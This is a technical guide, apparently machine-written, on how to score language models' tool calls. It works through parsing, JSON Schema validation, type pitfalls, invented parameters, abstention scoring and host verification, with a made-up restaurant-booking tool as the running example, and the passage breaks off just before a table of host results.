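# How to score a language model's tool calls: format, schema, types, arguments and invented parameters

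## What a tool call is and the ways it can be wrong

A tool call is a structured request that a language model writes to run a named function with given arguments. A language model only produces text, so it cannot fetch today's weather or book a restaurant table by itself. Developers therefore describe to the model some functions, called tools, that their own software can run. The model can then respond to a user with a request to run one. AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, act on the world mostly through tool calls. A scorer is a program that judges each call individually.

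### How a model gets tools and answers with a call

*How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, and the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a request, the developer's code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. (Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search.) Claude has no access to the code behind a developer's tool, only to the tool's description and its results.

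OpenAI's *Function calling* splits the same loop into five steps. The application sends the user's message together with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the code and sends the output back, and the model writes its final answer or returns more tool calls. A tool-call scorer checks the model's output from the second step, whether or not any code runs.

The model receives tool definitions as text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of a conversation, and Anthropic's *Define tools* shows a similar prompt that lists every function with its schema. Written rules influence the output but don't guarantee it, so models can break rules in their prompts. OpenAI's models call a tool by returning a function name and arguments in JSON, which writes data as named fields inside braces. One response can contain no calls,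 one, or several.

### What a schema contains

Take an invented tool, `book_table`, for a restaurant-booking service. Its definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields that a call may fill in. Each field that the tool declares is a parameter, and the value that a call gives for it is an argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both write schemas in a standard called JSON Schema:

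```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "description": "Book a table at a restaurant.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "restaurant": {"type": "string"},
      "date":       {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "party_size": {"type": "integer"},
      "seating":    {"type": "string", "enum": ["indoor", "outdoor"],
                     "default": "indoor"},
      "notes":      {"type": "string"}
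    },
    "required": ["restaurant", "date", "party_size"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

`properties` lists the parameters, and `type` sets the kind of value each one takes. JSON has no date type, so the date is a string with a `format` rule that specifies year, month and day in that order. `enum` lists the only allowed values. `required` names the parameters that every call must include, which leaves `seating` and `notes` optional. `additionalProperties: false` forbids any field outside the list; without that line, JSON Schema allows extra fields. `default` is only a note to the reader. A validator (the program that checks data against a schema) does not act on it, so the booking software must seat the party indoors when a call omits `seating`.

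A validator can only check rules written in the schema. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, gives the example of a money-transfer tool whose description says that amounts over $10,000 need a compliance code. A call for a larger sum without the code still passes validation, because the rule exists only as prose. A validator could check it if the schema expressed it as an if/then condition. `book_table` has similar gaps. For example, its schema allows a party size of -4.

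### The reference call and its syntax tree

The user writes: "Book a table for four at Blue Door on 12 March 2027, outside." The right answer is easy to agree on here:

```json
{"name": "book_table",
 "arguments": {"restaurant": "Blue Door", "date": "2027-03-12",
               "party_size": 4, "seating": "outdoor"}}
```

A benchmark pairs each request with such an answer, called the reference call, or with several if more than one call would be acceptable. In one real test item, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The tool declares two integers and a decimal number, and the reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model has to convert "60%" to 0.6, but the schema would also accept 60.0.

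That reference call is in Python while the one for `book_table` is in JSON. Two correct calls can also differ in spacing, quotation marks or the order of their arguments, so a character-by-character comparison would reject plenty of good ones. Scorers therefore parse the call first. The result is an abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree that a parser builds from a piece of code, which keeps the structure and drops the layout. Simplified a little, the reference call gives this one:

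```
book_table
├── restaurant = "Blue Door"     string
├── date       = "2027-03-12"    string
├── party_size = 4               integer
└── seating    = "outdoor"       string
```

Python's standard `ast` module represents a call as a node with three parts: `func` for the function, `args` for values given by position, and `keywords` for values given by name. Each constant keeps its type, so the number 4 and the string "4" are different leaves of the tree. A scorer can then compare the function, argument names, types and values in the tree for the model's call with those in the tree for the expected call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used benchmark, scores calls this way (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

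### Eight outputs for one request

Suppose eight models, or one model on eight tries, answer the Blue Door request. Each output except H is a complete call to `book_table` that differs from the reference call only as described in the second column.

| Output | Difference from the reference call | Fault | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | nothing to find |
| B | `party_size` is `"4"` | wrong type: a string in place of an integer | schema check |
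| C | no `seating` | omits an optional argument that the user's "outside" called for | comparison with the reference |
| D | adds `phone`: `"555-0100"` | invented parameter | schema check |
| E | `date` is `"2027-12-03"` | wrong value: 3 December | comparison with the reference |
| F | `restaurant` is `"blue-door"` | the name in another form, possibly harmless | comparison with the reference, if it is strict about spelling |
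| G | adds `notes`: `"window seat"` | unsupported value: the user mentioned no window | comparison with the reference, or a search for the value's source in the request |
| H | stops at `{"name": "book_table", "arguments": {"restaurant": "Blue Door", "date": "2027-03` | incomplete JSON | parsing |

The fault in B is common enough that Anthropic's *Strict tool use* warns about nearly the same case, in which a booking system needs `passengers: 2` but may get `"2"` or `"two"`.

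C follows the schema but books the user a table indoors. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists this fault, leaving out an optional argument that the model could have inferred, among those that remain after software has forced every call to fit its schema. But leaving out an optional argument is often fine. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026), which tests a small model for phones, the reference call for sending an email included `create_chooser: false`. The model gave only the recipient, subject and body, and the evaluation logged an error even though the phone would have done the right thing. C would be equally harmless if the Blue Door user had asked to sit inside.

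D and G both add something the user didn't ask for. A validator rejects D because `book_table` has no phone field, but accepts G because the notes field takes any string. Comparing G with the reference would show that the notes are extra. To see why they are wrong, a scorer has to check the request and find that it doesn't mention a window. (A window seat is also an odd request for a table outside.) If the tool had a phone field, D would have the same problem as G, since the user gave no number.

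E is a real date in the right format, but it is the wrong date, probably because the model swapped the day and the month. Errors like this can make up most of a model's failures. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports calendar calls that software had forced to fit the schema. All of them were valid, but only 48.0% were correct, 43.5 percentage points fewer than when a plain prompt asked for JSON. Of the 104 failures, 102 had only the meeting length wrong. In one, the date, time, attendee and topic were correct, but the length was wrongly set to 180 minutes.

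A human reviewer might well accept F. If the booking service looks restaurants up by short identifiers, "blue-door" could even be the better argument, but if it looks them up by name, the booking fails. The schema requires only a string, so it doesn't show which is the case. Someone has to find out how the service behaves, or decide how lenient the comparison should be, before F can be scored.

H may have nothing to do with how well the model understood the request. Developers cap the length of a reply, and a reply that reaches the cap can end halfway through a call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises sending the request again with a higher cap. The response includes a field that gives the reason the model stopped, so a scorer can tell a truncated call from one the model wrote badly.

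All eight outputs aim at the right tool, so they leave out many kinds of error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, repeats a list of seven recurring errors from an earlier study, ToolScan. B, D, E and H correspond to four of them (wrong argument types, wrong argument names, wrong argument values and bad formatting). The other three are too few calls, repeated calls and made-up function names. C has no obvious place on the list. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) starts a step earlier, with whether the request needs a tool, whether this particular tool is relevant, and whether the request contains enough information to fill in the arguments. "Book a table at Blue Door" fails the last test because it gives no date or party size, so the model should abstain, meaning make no call, and ask the user for the missing details.

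### Why one verdict is too few

A single right-or-wrong score can count a misread date and a missing bracket as the same failure. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 downloadable models on 750 items each from the Berkeley benchmark and sorted the failures into six types. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and granite-20b-code had similar scores, with 53% and 58% of their calls right, but 37% of Llama's outputs had an argument of the wrong type, while the checker could not parse 32% of granite's. Nearly half of the wrong calls from the best model, watt-tool-70B, had a wrong value.

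These faults need different repairs. One common repair is constrained decoding, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer as "strict mode". As the model writes, software blocks any text that would break the schema. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested it with five small models on 14 tasks. Every output then matched its schema, whereas the rate had been as low as 78.6% without the constraint. On a task about reading receipts, two models had written prices as strings, like B's party size, and the constraint raised their accuracy from 0% to 100%. Another task required two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without the constraint, and Chavan recommends a larger model or a better prompt for such cases.

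The percentages are rough because they come from only fourteen hand-written tasks, but other evidence points the same way. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that constrained decoding, which forces calls to follow the schema, added 0.0 points of AST accuracy (the share of calls that fully match the reference) for models whose calls already parsed. Constrained decoding would rule out B and D but not E or G. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field but lets the model write `null` for an optional one, so the missing `seating` in C would most likely become `seating: null`, and the user would still sit indoors.

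When the model gets a second attempt, the message sent to it can depend on the fault. *RGFC* (2026) builds a different correction for each type of failure from the schema and the model's own output, without revealing the right answer. After a wrong function name, the message refers the model to the list of tools. After an invented value, it tells the model to use only what the user stated or leave the argument out. Neither message would help H, which needs more room.

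### The order of the checks

The checks depend on one another, and that mostly settles their order:

1. Find the call in the output and parse it.
2. Check that the function is one of the tools on offer.
3. Check the arguments against the schema: required fields, types, allowed values, extra fields.
4. Compare the call with the reference call.
5. Trace each value to the request, the conversation or an earlier tool result.

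A scorer can't check types until the call parses, and comparing arguments means little if the function is wrong. Parsing, the function check and the schema check need only the output and the tool definitions, so they can run on live traffic, where nobody has written a reference call. Tracing values needs the conversation but no reference call, so a scorer without reference calls can go directly from the schema check to tracing.

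A cascade scorer stops at the first failure it finds. *Live API-Bench* (2025) sorts errors this way, using a script from the Berkeley benchmark. It applies eight labels in a fixed order: no usable JSON, wrong number of calls, wrong structure, made-up function, wrong function, missing required parameter, unexpected parameter, and wrong value or type.

Wrong values and wrong types share a label, so B and E would be labeled the same, although a schema check catches B and can never catch E. The error categories in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) also overlap here. Values that violate the schema count as technical errors and "incorrect value types" count as errors of meaning, so B fits both.

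Stopping at the first error also hides any others. If a call has both D's phone number and E's December date, the scorer counts only the phone number error until somebody fixes that error and reruns the test. Some scorers instead run every check they can and average the results.

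## Extracting the call from the model's output

A scorer first has to extract the call from the model's output. The output's format is valid if a parser can read it as a tool call. Parsing can fail because the model wrote a malformed call, the prompt left the format unclear, or the parser didn't recognize a valid call. The scorer usually counts all three as model errors, so its builder has to work out beforehand which failures are the model's fault.

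### Native calls and calls in text

In native mode, the developer passes the tool definitions through the provider's interface, which returns any call in a field separate from the model's prose, so the scorer has little to extract. In an example from OpenAI, a model extracts symbols from a code file, and the grader reads them from `function.arguments.symbols`.

In text mode, also called prompt mode, the prompt contains the tool definitions and the model writes the call as ordinary text, usually JSON or Python, which the scorer has to parse. Models without native tool-call support need this mode, and so do some experiments. For example, *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) uses it to compare notations for tool schemas and calls, because native interfaces return calls only as JSON.

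Native mode still involves a parser, but the provider's server runs it. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran the Berkeley benchmark on models served with vLLM, which has built-in parsers for different call styles. The study could not determine which style the Velvet models had learned. A zero caused by a parser that expects the wrong style doesn't measure a model's ability to call tools. The study also tested models that support both modes in both and reported the better result, which gave them an extra chance to score well. A fairer comparison fixes the mode in advance, preferably the one the finished product will use.

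### Parsing A and H

Output A, the correct call, looks like this in Python:

```python
[book_table(restaurant="Blue Door", date="2027-03-12",
            party_size=4, seating="outdoor")]
```

Meta added a port of the Berkeley scorer, version 3, to Llama Stack, its toolkit for building AI applications. The port deletes line breaks, adds an outer square bracket if one is missing, then strips the brackets and gives the rest to Python's `ast` module. From the resulting tree it collects the function name and the named arguments:

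```python
[{"book_table": {"restaurant": "Blue Door", "date": "2027-03-12",
                 "party_size": 4, "seating": "outdoor"}}]
```

The party size is still an integer, so the type check can work. A JSON parser gets the same content from the JSON version of A.

H breaks off inside the date. In Python form its last characters would be `date="2027-03`, and the parser raises a syntax error because the string never closes. The port records a decoding failure and the item scores zero. A JSON parser fails at the same place.

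If the length cap cut H off, the tester's settings are to blame, unless the model rambled until it reached a generous cap, in which case the zero is fair.

### Strict parsing or repair

Repairing cut-off output is generally a bad idea. A repair program could close H's open string and braces, but the resulting call would have the date "2027-03" and no party size. The schema check would reject it, and the scorer would report a missing argument when the real problem was truncation. Worse, if a call for 12 people stopped after the 1, closing the braces could produce a valid booking for one person.

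Missing punctuation is less dangerous. The Llama Stack port accepts a call without its outer brackets, and it reads the unquoted value in `seating=outdoor` as the string "outdoor". It also evaluates arithmetic, so `party_size=2+2` becomes 4, but its method is unsafe because it passes the expression to Python's `eval`, which runs any code the model put there. Whether to penalize the model for these small mistakes depends on the product. If the booking service's own software would reject the call, the scorer should too.

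The port is strict about some outputs that have little wrong with them. `book_table("Blue Door", "2027-03-12", 4)` is valid Python, but the port ignores plain positional values and returns a call with no arguments. Unless the prompt asked for named arguments, this is a parser error, but the item would later fail as if the model had left out every required field.

Text around the call causes similar trouble. The port raises a syntax error if "Sure, here is the booking:" comes before A. The model broke an instruction only if the prompt asked for the call and nothing else. Otherwise the prompt is at fault, since a friendly opening is normal in a chat. Kutschka and Geiger avoided the problem by asking for one object per turn, with a `thought` field for the model's reasoning, so the model didn't need to write anything outside the object.

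The alternative is a parser that searches the text. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) parses tolerantly and then scores strictly. Its parser tries many styles, including Python calls, JSON inside several kinds of tag, and lines that begin "Action:" and "Action Input:". It accepts six names for the field that holds the function name, including `tool` and `action`, and five for the arguments. This approach is sensible for testing whether a model can choose the right call, but the score is weak evidence that the call would run in software that expects one format. A parser that searches also needs a rule for outputs that contain a draft call and then a corrected one, because taking the first would penalize the model for a mistake it had fixed.

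When it can't parse the output in any format, *AgentRobustBench* records an empty list of calls and counts it as an "omitted tool call". H would probably get that label, although the model plainly tried to make a call. A separate label for unparseable output would avoid the confusion.

### Nested strings, several calls and dotted names

Some native interfaces, OpenAI's among them, return the arguments as a string that itself contains JSON:

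```json
{"name": "book_table",
 "arguments": "{\"restaurant\": \"Blue Door\", \"party_size\": 4, ...}"}
```

The scorer has to parse the outer object and then decode the arguments string once. If it skips the second step, this parser error makes every call seem to have text where its arguments should be. The scorer should leave the values inside the arguments string as they are. B's party size is the string `"4"`, and a routine that decodes every string it finds would turn it into the number 4, so B would wrongly pass.

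In the Berkeley categories that need exactly one call, Llama Stack's port of the scoring code fails any output with more or fewer, so a model that writes the same call twice fails. This is fair, since the call would run twice. The port can also reject calls because of how it parses them. It accepts two calls separated by a comma, but if they are on separate lines without one, it deletes the line break, joins them and gets a syntax error. It also parses the whole list at once, so a defect in one call loses the others. Parsing each call separately would save the good ones, and the item would then fail for having too few calls, which is more informative than a parsing failure.

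Native interfaces can also fail when a model has to make many calls at once. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for increasing numbers of calls in one step. Somewhere between 70 and 72, native mode began dropping the calls entirely. When the same model instead wrote a Python script that made the calls, it produced all 100 requested. Missing calls at that size therefore don't show that the model didn't know which ones to make.

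Dots in function names are a problem only for the test software. Hugging Face's copy of the Berkeley data includes a tool called `math.sum`. According to *BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), a web page with AI-generated text, the interfaces of OpenAI, Mistral and Google change such a name to `math_sum`, and the Berkeley scorer allows for this. A scorer that doesn't allow for it would report a wrong function every time. Changing underscores back into dots would break names that originally had underscores, such as `book_table`, so the safest method is to keep a list that pairs each name sent to the model with the original.

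### How often parsing fails

Parsing failures are now rare for models trained on the format the scorer expects. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets (their own, APIGen and ToolAce). They classified the errors on the 200 Berkeley items in the "parallel-multiple" category, where the model must choose several functions and call them all.

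| Training examples | Unparseable | Wrong number of calls | Right number, but no match | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| APIGen | 1% | 5.5% | 10% | 83.5% |
| ToolAce | 2% | 36% | 7% | 55% |

Even for the ToolAce model, unparseable output accounts for only four of 90 failures. It fails mostly by making the wrong number of calls, usually too few. These models are small and had just been trained on the format, so we can infer little from the table about models using an unfamiliar one. The Berkeley checker could not parse 32% of granite-20b-code's output, as the previous section mentioned.

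Patel and colleagues tested how an unfamiliar format affects stronger models. They ran 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 Berkeley items, once with native JSON calls and once with the calls in a Python script. The script called stand-in functions that only returned their arguments, and the scorer read the arguments from the printed output. A script that crashed scored zero. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, and GPT-5.6-Terra rose from 73.5% to 84.1%. The other three lost 19.7 to 26.9 points, with GPT-4o falling from 81.9% to 55.0%.

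In scripts longer than a line, all three models wrote the two characters `\n` where a real line break belonged, and Python stopped with a syntax error. Patel and colleagues suggest that training fixed this in newer models, but the release dates don't fit that explanation well, since GPT-5.4-mini makes the error and came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, which doesn't. Either way, the models wrote broken code and should fail on format. The 20 or so points they lost don't show poor judgement about tools, because the same models got about 80% of the items right in native mode.

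Changing only the prompt can lower a model's score. Kutschka and Geiger gave five open model configurations their tool schemas in TOON, a compact notation that replaces most of JSON's brackets and quotation marks with indentation. The models still had to write their calls in JSON. Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on the Berkeley benchmark's original, researcher-written items. The researchers suspect that smaller models have seen too little TOON in training. The same model gained 13 points from TOON on another benchmark, so the notation isn't simply harder to read. When the models also had to write their calls in TOON, most of them did badly on parallel calls. In longer tasks, each failed parse led to an extra round of reasoning, which offset some or all of the tokens saved by the shorter notation.

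Version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard tests for this weakness, which it calls format sensitivity. The benchmark's page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists the test alongside new ones for web search and memory. *BFCL Practical Guide* says the leaderboard reports the result separately and leaves it out of the total score. If so, two models with equal totals may differ greatly in how much a change of prompt format hurts them, and a developer who plans to use text mode would need to check the separate figure.

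### Scoring abstention

The Berkeley benchmark tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool in its "irrelevance" category, where none of the tools offered can answer the request. The first item in the Hugging Face copy asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 meters and a height of 5. The only tool calculates body mass index, so the reference answer is an empty list.

A model that abstains will normally say so in a sentence, which doesn't parse as a call, so the scorer has to count some parsing failures as correct. On irrelevance items, the Llama Stack port counts all of them as correct. A comment in its code defines "no function call" as either a decoding failure or a decoded result that contains no call, and the code gives a point in both cases.

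| Output for the triangle item | Parses as a call? | Score | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of my tools can work out an area." | no | 1 | abstained |
| `[determine_body_mass_index(weight=10, height=5)]` | yes | 0 | called a tool that doesn't fit |
| `[determine_body_mass_index(weight=10, height=5` | no | 1 | tried the same call and left out the end |

The third model made the same bad decision as the second and wrote it down worse, yet it gets the point.

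Suppose two models each try to call a tool on 60 of 240 irrelevance items. The first writes every call correctly and scores 180 out of 240, or 75%. The second garbles 12 of its 60 calls, which the scorer counts as abstentions, so it scores 192, or 80%. In general, if a model tries to call a tool on a share *c* of the items and a share *u* of those attempts can't be parsed, its score is 1 − *c*(1 − *u*). A model that tried to call a tool on every irrelevance item and garbled 32% of its calls, the rate for granite-20b-code, would score 32%. It would still lose points in the other categories, where a garbled call scores zero.

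The effect is tiny among models that write clean calls. Greenstein and colleagues report that their three models scored between 92.9% and 97.5% on irrelevance and that every error was a real function call, such as a lawsuit search for a question about traffic laws in Texas. The Berkeley rule nearly guarantees this, because it never counts an unparseable attempt as an error. But these models' output almost always parsed in the parallel-multiple category, so few of their successes on irrelevance are likely to be garbled attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the extra training scored 1.3%, about three items in 240, so it wrote a readable call nearly every time.

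A better scorer would sort these outputs into calls, abstentions and broken attempts. It would catch most broken attempts by searching unparseable text for the name of an offered tool followed by an opening parenthesis, or for the beginning of a JSON call. It could then count them as failures in both kinds of item.

A reply with no tool call can be right or wrong. If a user says only "Book a table at Blue Door", the model should ask for the missing details. If it replies "Your table is booked!" without making a call, a scorer that checks only for the absence of a call would still pass it. The When2Call benchmark separates calling a tool from answering directly and from asking for clarification. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) adapted it for spoken requests in *From Text to Voice*, and the best of the seven speech-capable models they tested scored 71.9.

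## Checking the call against its schema and types

After parsing, a scorer looks up the function name in the list of tools that the model received and checks the arguments against that tool's schema. A call is schema-valid if it satisfies every rule in the schema. The check always gives the same result for the same call, but a wrong call can still pass. Five of the eight Blue Door outputs are schema-valid, and three of those five are wrong.

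### How a validator works

The Python function below handles the rules that most tool schemas use. It takes a value and a schema and returns a list of errors, so an empty list means the value is valid.

```python
import re

JSON_TYPES = {"string": str, "boolean": bool, "object": dict,
              "array": list, "null": type(None)}

def has_type(value, kind):
    if kind == "integer":
        return type(value) is int or (type(value) is float
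                                      and value.is_integer())
    if kind == "number":
        return type(value) in (int, float)
    return type(value) is JSON_TYPES[kind]

def check(value, schema, path="arguments"):
    errors = []
    kinds = schema.get("type", [])
    if isinstance(kinds, str):
        kinds = [kinds]
    if kinds and not any(has_type(value, k) for k in kinds):
        errors.append(f"{path}: wrong type")
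    if "enum" in schema and value not in schema["enum"]:
        errors.append(f"{path}: not an allowed value")
    if "pattern" in schema and type(value) is str:
        if not re.search(schema["pattern"], value):
            errors.append(f"{path}: does not match the pattern")
    if type(value) is dict:
        fields = schema.get("properties", {})
        for name in schema.get("required", []):
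            if name not in value:
                errors.append(f"{path}.{name}: missing")
        for name, item in value.items():
            if name in fields:
                errors += check(item, fields[name], f"{path}.{name}")
            elif schema.get("additionalProperties") is False:
                errors.append(f"{path}.{name}: unknown field")
    if type(value) is list:
        for i, item in enumerate(value):
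            errors += check(item, schema.get("items", {}), f"{path}[{i}]")
    return errors
```

For a call to `book_table`, the function first checks that the arguments as a whole form an object and that this object contains the three fields listed in `required`. It then calls itself on each field's value with that field's own schema. There, `party_size` must be an integer, and `seating` must be the string "indoor" or "outdoor". A field with no schema of its own is an error only if `additionalProperties` is false.

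Nested data needs nothing extra. Suppose the booking service adds an optional guest list:

```json
"guests": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "name":       {"type": "string"},
      "high_chair": {"type": "boolean"}
    },
    "required": ["name"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The function applies the `items` schema to each guest. If the second guest has no name, it returns `arguments.guests[1].name: missing`, which is precise enough to send back to the model. It can't detect that a party of four has only three guests listed, because JSON Schema has no standard keyword for comparing one field with another.

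The full standard has many more keywords, so a scorer should normally use a maintained library. Some of the rules are looser than they look, whichever library it uses:

- `required` only checks that the name is present. An empty string for `restaurant` passes, unless the schema also sets `minLength` to 1.
- `pattern` matches anywhere in the string. As Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022), in *JSON Schema Validation*, point out, the standard doesn't tie a pattern to the start and end of the value. The pattern `[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}` therefore accepts "any day after 2027-03-12". Adding `^` at the front and `$` at the end fixes this, though "2027-99-99" still passes.
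- Most rules apply to only one type of value. The core specification, IETF's *JSON Schema* (2022), gives `maxLength` as an example: it limits strings and accepts every number. (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards.) In the same way, a field with `"maximum": 12` and no `type` rejects 13 but accepts "thirteen".

`enum` is stricter. It needs an exact match, so "Outdoor" with a capital letter fails.

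### The eight outputs against the schema

H never reaches this check because it doesn't parse. The other seven give these results:

| Output | Result | Is the call right? |
|---|---|---|
| A | valid | yes |
| B | `party_size`: wrong type | right number, written as a string |
| C | valid | no, it books a table indoors |
| D | `phone`: unknown field | no, it invents a phone number |
| E | valid | no, it books 3 December |
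| F | valid | depends on how the service looks up restaurants |
| G | valid | no, it adds a request that the user didn't make |

Five of the seven calls, or 71%, are therefore schema-valid, but only A is certainly right. B fails the schema check but would probably do less harm than E, which passes.

A better schema would catch some of these errors. If `seating` were a required field, C would fail, and the model would have to choose between indoor and outdoor every time. If the service removed the free-text `notes` field, G would fail like D. But no sensible schema can reject E, because 3 December is the right date for some other customer. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) state the underlying rule in *JSON Schema*, a draft of the next version of the standard. Validation may depend only on the schema and the input being checked. It therefore can't use the user's request, today's date or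 the list of restaurants that exist, so a booking for last year at a restaurant that doesn't exist is valid too.

This is why scorers for live systems pair the schema check with one that reads the conversation. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks records of agents at work. One of its evaluators checks types, bounds and required parameters, and another checks whether each value comes from the conversation. Both use a language model as a judge. A validator would do the first check with less compute and without the judge's occasional mistakes. The judge is more useful for rules that exist only in prose. In an airline example, AgentPex extracted the rule that the payment ID in a booking must exist in the user's profile, which an ordinary schema can't express.

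### Unknown fields

D fails only because the schema contains `additionalProperties: false`. If the developer leaves the line out, D is valid, phone number and all.

Developers sometimes leave this line out. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a page about a test of real tool calls, prints two tool schemas from the test data, one for a search tool and one for fetching web pages. Neither has the line. Both also state a limit only in the description (at most five queries, at most ten addresses), so a search call with 50 queries and an invented `language` field would pass the schema check.

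If a schema allows undeclared fields, a scorer can reject them by adding `"additionalProperties": false` before it validates the call. Whether that is fair depends on the software behind the tool. A Python function that receives the arguments by name raises an error when it gets one it doesn't declare, so an extra field is a real failure there. A web service that ignores unknown fields will still make the booking, so the scorer could report the field without failing the call. An invented phone number can still matter, though, if the service stores it.

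`additionalProperties: false` also applies only to the object in which it appears. In the guest list above, the inner one makes the scorer reject an `age` added to any guest. If only the outer object had it, the scorer would reject an invented field at the top level of the call but accept the same field inside a guest.

The opposite mistake is a schema that no call can satisfy. Developers sometimes extend a schema with the keyword `allOf`, which requires a value to satisfy both the original schema and a second one. JSON Schema's *object*, a page of the standard's official guide, gives the example of an address schema that allows no extra fields, combined with one that requires a `type`, either residential or business. An address with a type fails the first schema and an address without one fails the second, so every model would score zero on such a tool. The guide's remedy is a newer keyword,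 `unevaluatedProperties`, which takes account of the fields in both schemas. Running the reference call through the validator before testing any model would expose this problem and many other mistakes in the test data.

### Formats and versions

`book_table` declares its date with `"format": "date"`, but by default this only describes the value and doesn't restrict it. Wright and colleagues write that a validator may check formats but must leave the check off unless somebody turns it on. *Schema Validation*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python validator jsonschema, describes `format` as "strictly informational" unless the caller supplies a format checker. Without one, a call with the date "next Friday" is valid.

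Turning on format checking may not be enough. The standard lets a validator accept any value for a format it doesn't support, and the Python library needs extra packages for some formats. The simplest safeguard is to give the validator a call with an obviously bad date and see whether it rejects it. A pattern is a reasonable backup, since validators enforce patterns by default.

The version of the standard matters as well. A schema can name its version in the `$schema` field. If that field is missing, as it is in `book_table`, the IETF specification leaves the behavior to the validator. The versions differ on whether 4.0 is an integer. JSON Schema's *Numeric types* treats 1 and 1.0 as the same value and counts both as integers. A conformance test on MetaCPAN, an archive of Perl software, requires validators to reject 1.0 as an integer. That test is for draft 4, an early version that some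 tools still use. Two correct validators can therefore give different results for a call with `"party_size": 4.0`.

The differences may shrink. According to the IETF's *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* (2026), at least five drafts describe JSON Schema, and the IETF approved a group to work on it in April 2026. Dusseault and colleagues warn that their draft isn't ready for developers to adopt. For now, a scorer should use one version throughout and report it with the results.

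### 4, 4.0, "4", true and null

Many scorers do without a validator and check types with a line of Python such as `isinstance(value, int)`. For `party_size` the two methods give different answers:

| Value in the call | Current JSON Schema | `isinstance(value, int)` |
|---|---|---|
| `4` | valid | accepts |
| `4.0` | valid | rejects |
| `"4"` | invalid | rejects |
| `true` | invalid | accepts |
| `null` | invalid | rejects |

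Python reads `4.0` as a decimal number, so the one-line check rejects a value that the standard allows. It accepts `true` because Python treats `True` as a kind of integer, equal to 1. JSON keeps true and false separate from numbers. The `has_type` function above avoids both problems by comparing exact types and testing whether a decimal has a fractional part. (The Berkeley checker has type rules of its own, which differ again.)

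A similar error can occur with calls written in Python, because jsonschema validates Python objects rather than JSON text. JSON Schema's *Type-specific Keywords* pairs a JSON array with a Python list, so a call containing the tuple `guests=("Ana", "Ben")` may fail as if the model had not sent a list. Converting the parsed arguments to JSON and back before the check turns tuples into lists. If a JSON call gives `party_size` twice, Python's standard parser keeps only the second value and gives no warning, so the validator can't detect the conflict.

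Null is different from a missing field. C leaves `seating` out, and the call is valid. If the model had written `"seating": null`, the call would fail, because null is neither a string nor one of the two allowed values. This matters most under OpenAI's strict mode, where an omitted optional field arrives as null. To use that mode, the developer has to add null to both the type and the allowed values of `seating`. A scorer that still uses the original schema will wrongly fail a call with null in that field, so it needs the schema that the model received.

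A validator never converts B's "4" to 4. Dusseault and colleagues state that keywords must not modify the input. If B passes, some other code converted the value first. Passing B is fair if the finished product does the same conversion before it runs the tool, because B would then book the right table. If the real tool crashes on a string, passing B is unfair to the developer because it hides a failure that users will encounter.

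Where conversion is fair, the scorer should convert only fields that the schema declares as numbers, and only strings that are plainly a number, such as "4" but not "four" or "4 or 5". An identifier such as "0417" must remain a string, or it loses its leading zero. True and false need particular care, because Python treats any non-empty string as true, so `bool("false")` returns `True`. It also helps to report the score both with and without conversion, since the difference is the share of calls that depend on the product's software to repair them.

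### Checking the companies that host a model

Schema checks can also test whether a host is running a model properly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes its Kimi K2 models so that anyone can host them, and users complained that tool calls worked worse with some hosts than with others. The company's answer, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends 4,000 requests to each host, compares the responses with those of Moonshot's official service, and reports two numbers.

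Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model decides to call a tool on the same requests as the official one. Count the requests on which both make a call (*TP*), only the host does (*FP*) and only the official service does (*FN*). Then:

- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), the share of the host's calls that the official service also made
- recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*), the share of the official service's calls that the host also made
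- trigger similarity = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), known as the F1 score

Schema accuracy is the number of responses whose calls satisfy the schema divided by the number of responses that contain calls.

The models choose their words partly at random, so even the official service doesn't reproduce its own decisions. Repeated runs of Kimi K2 0905, one version of the model, agreed with each other at an average F1 of 84%, and Moonshot AI accepts hosts that reach 80%. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, the average was 76% and the threshold is 73%. The company publishes exact similarity figures only for hosts that fall short. These are some of its results for Kimi K2 0905 from November 15, 2025:

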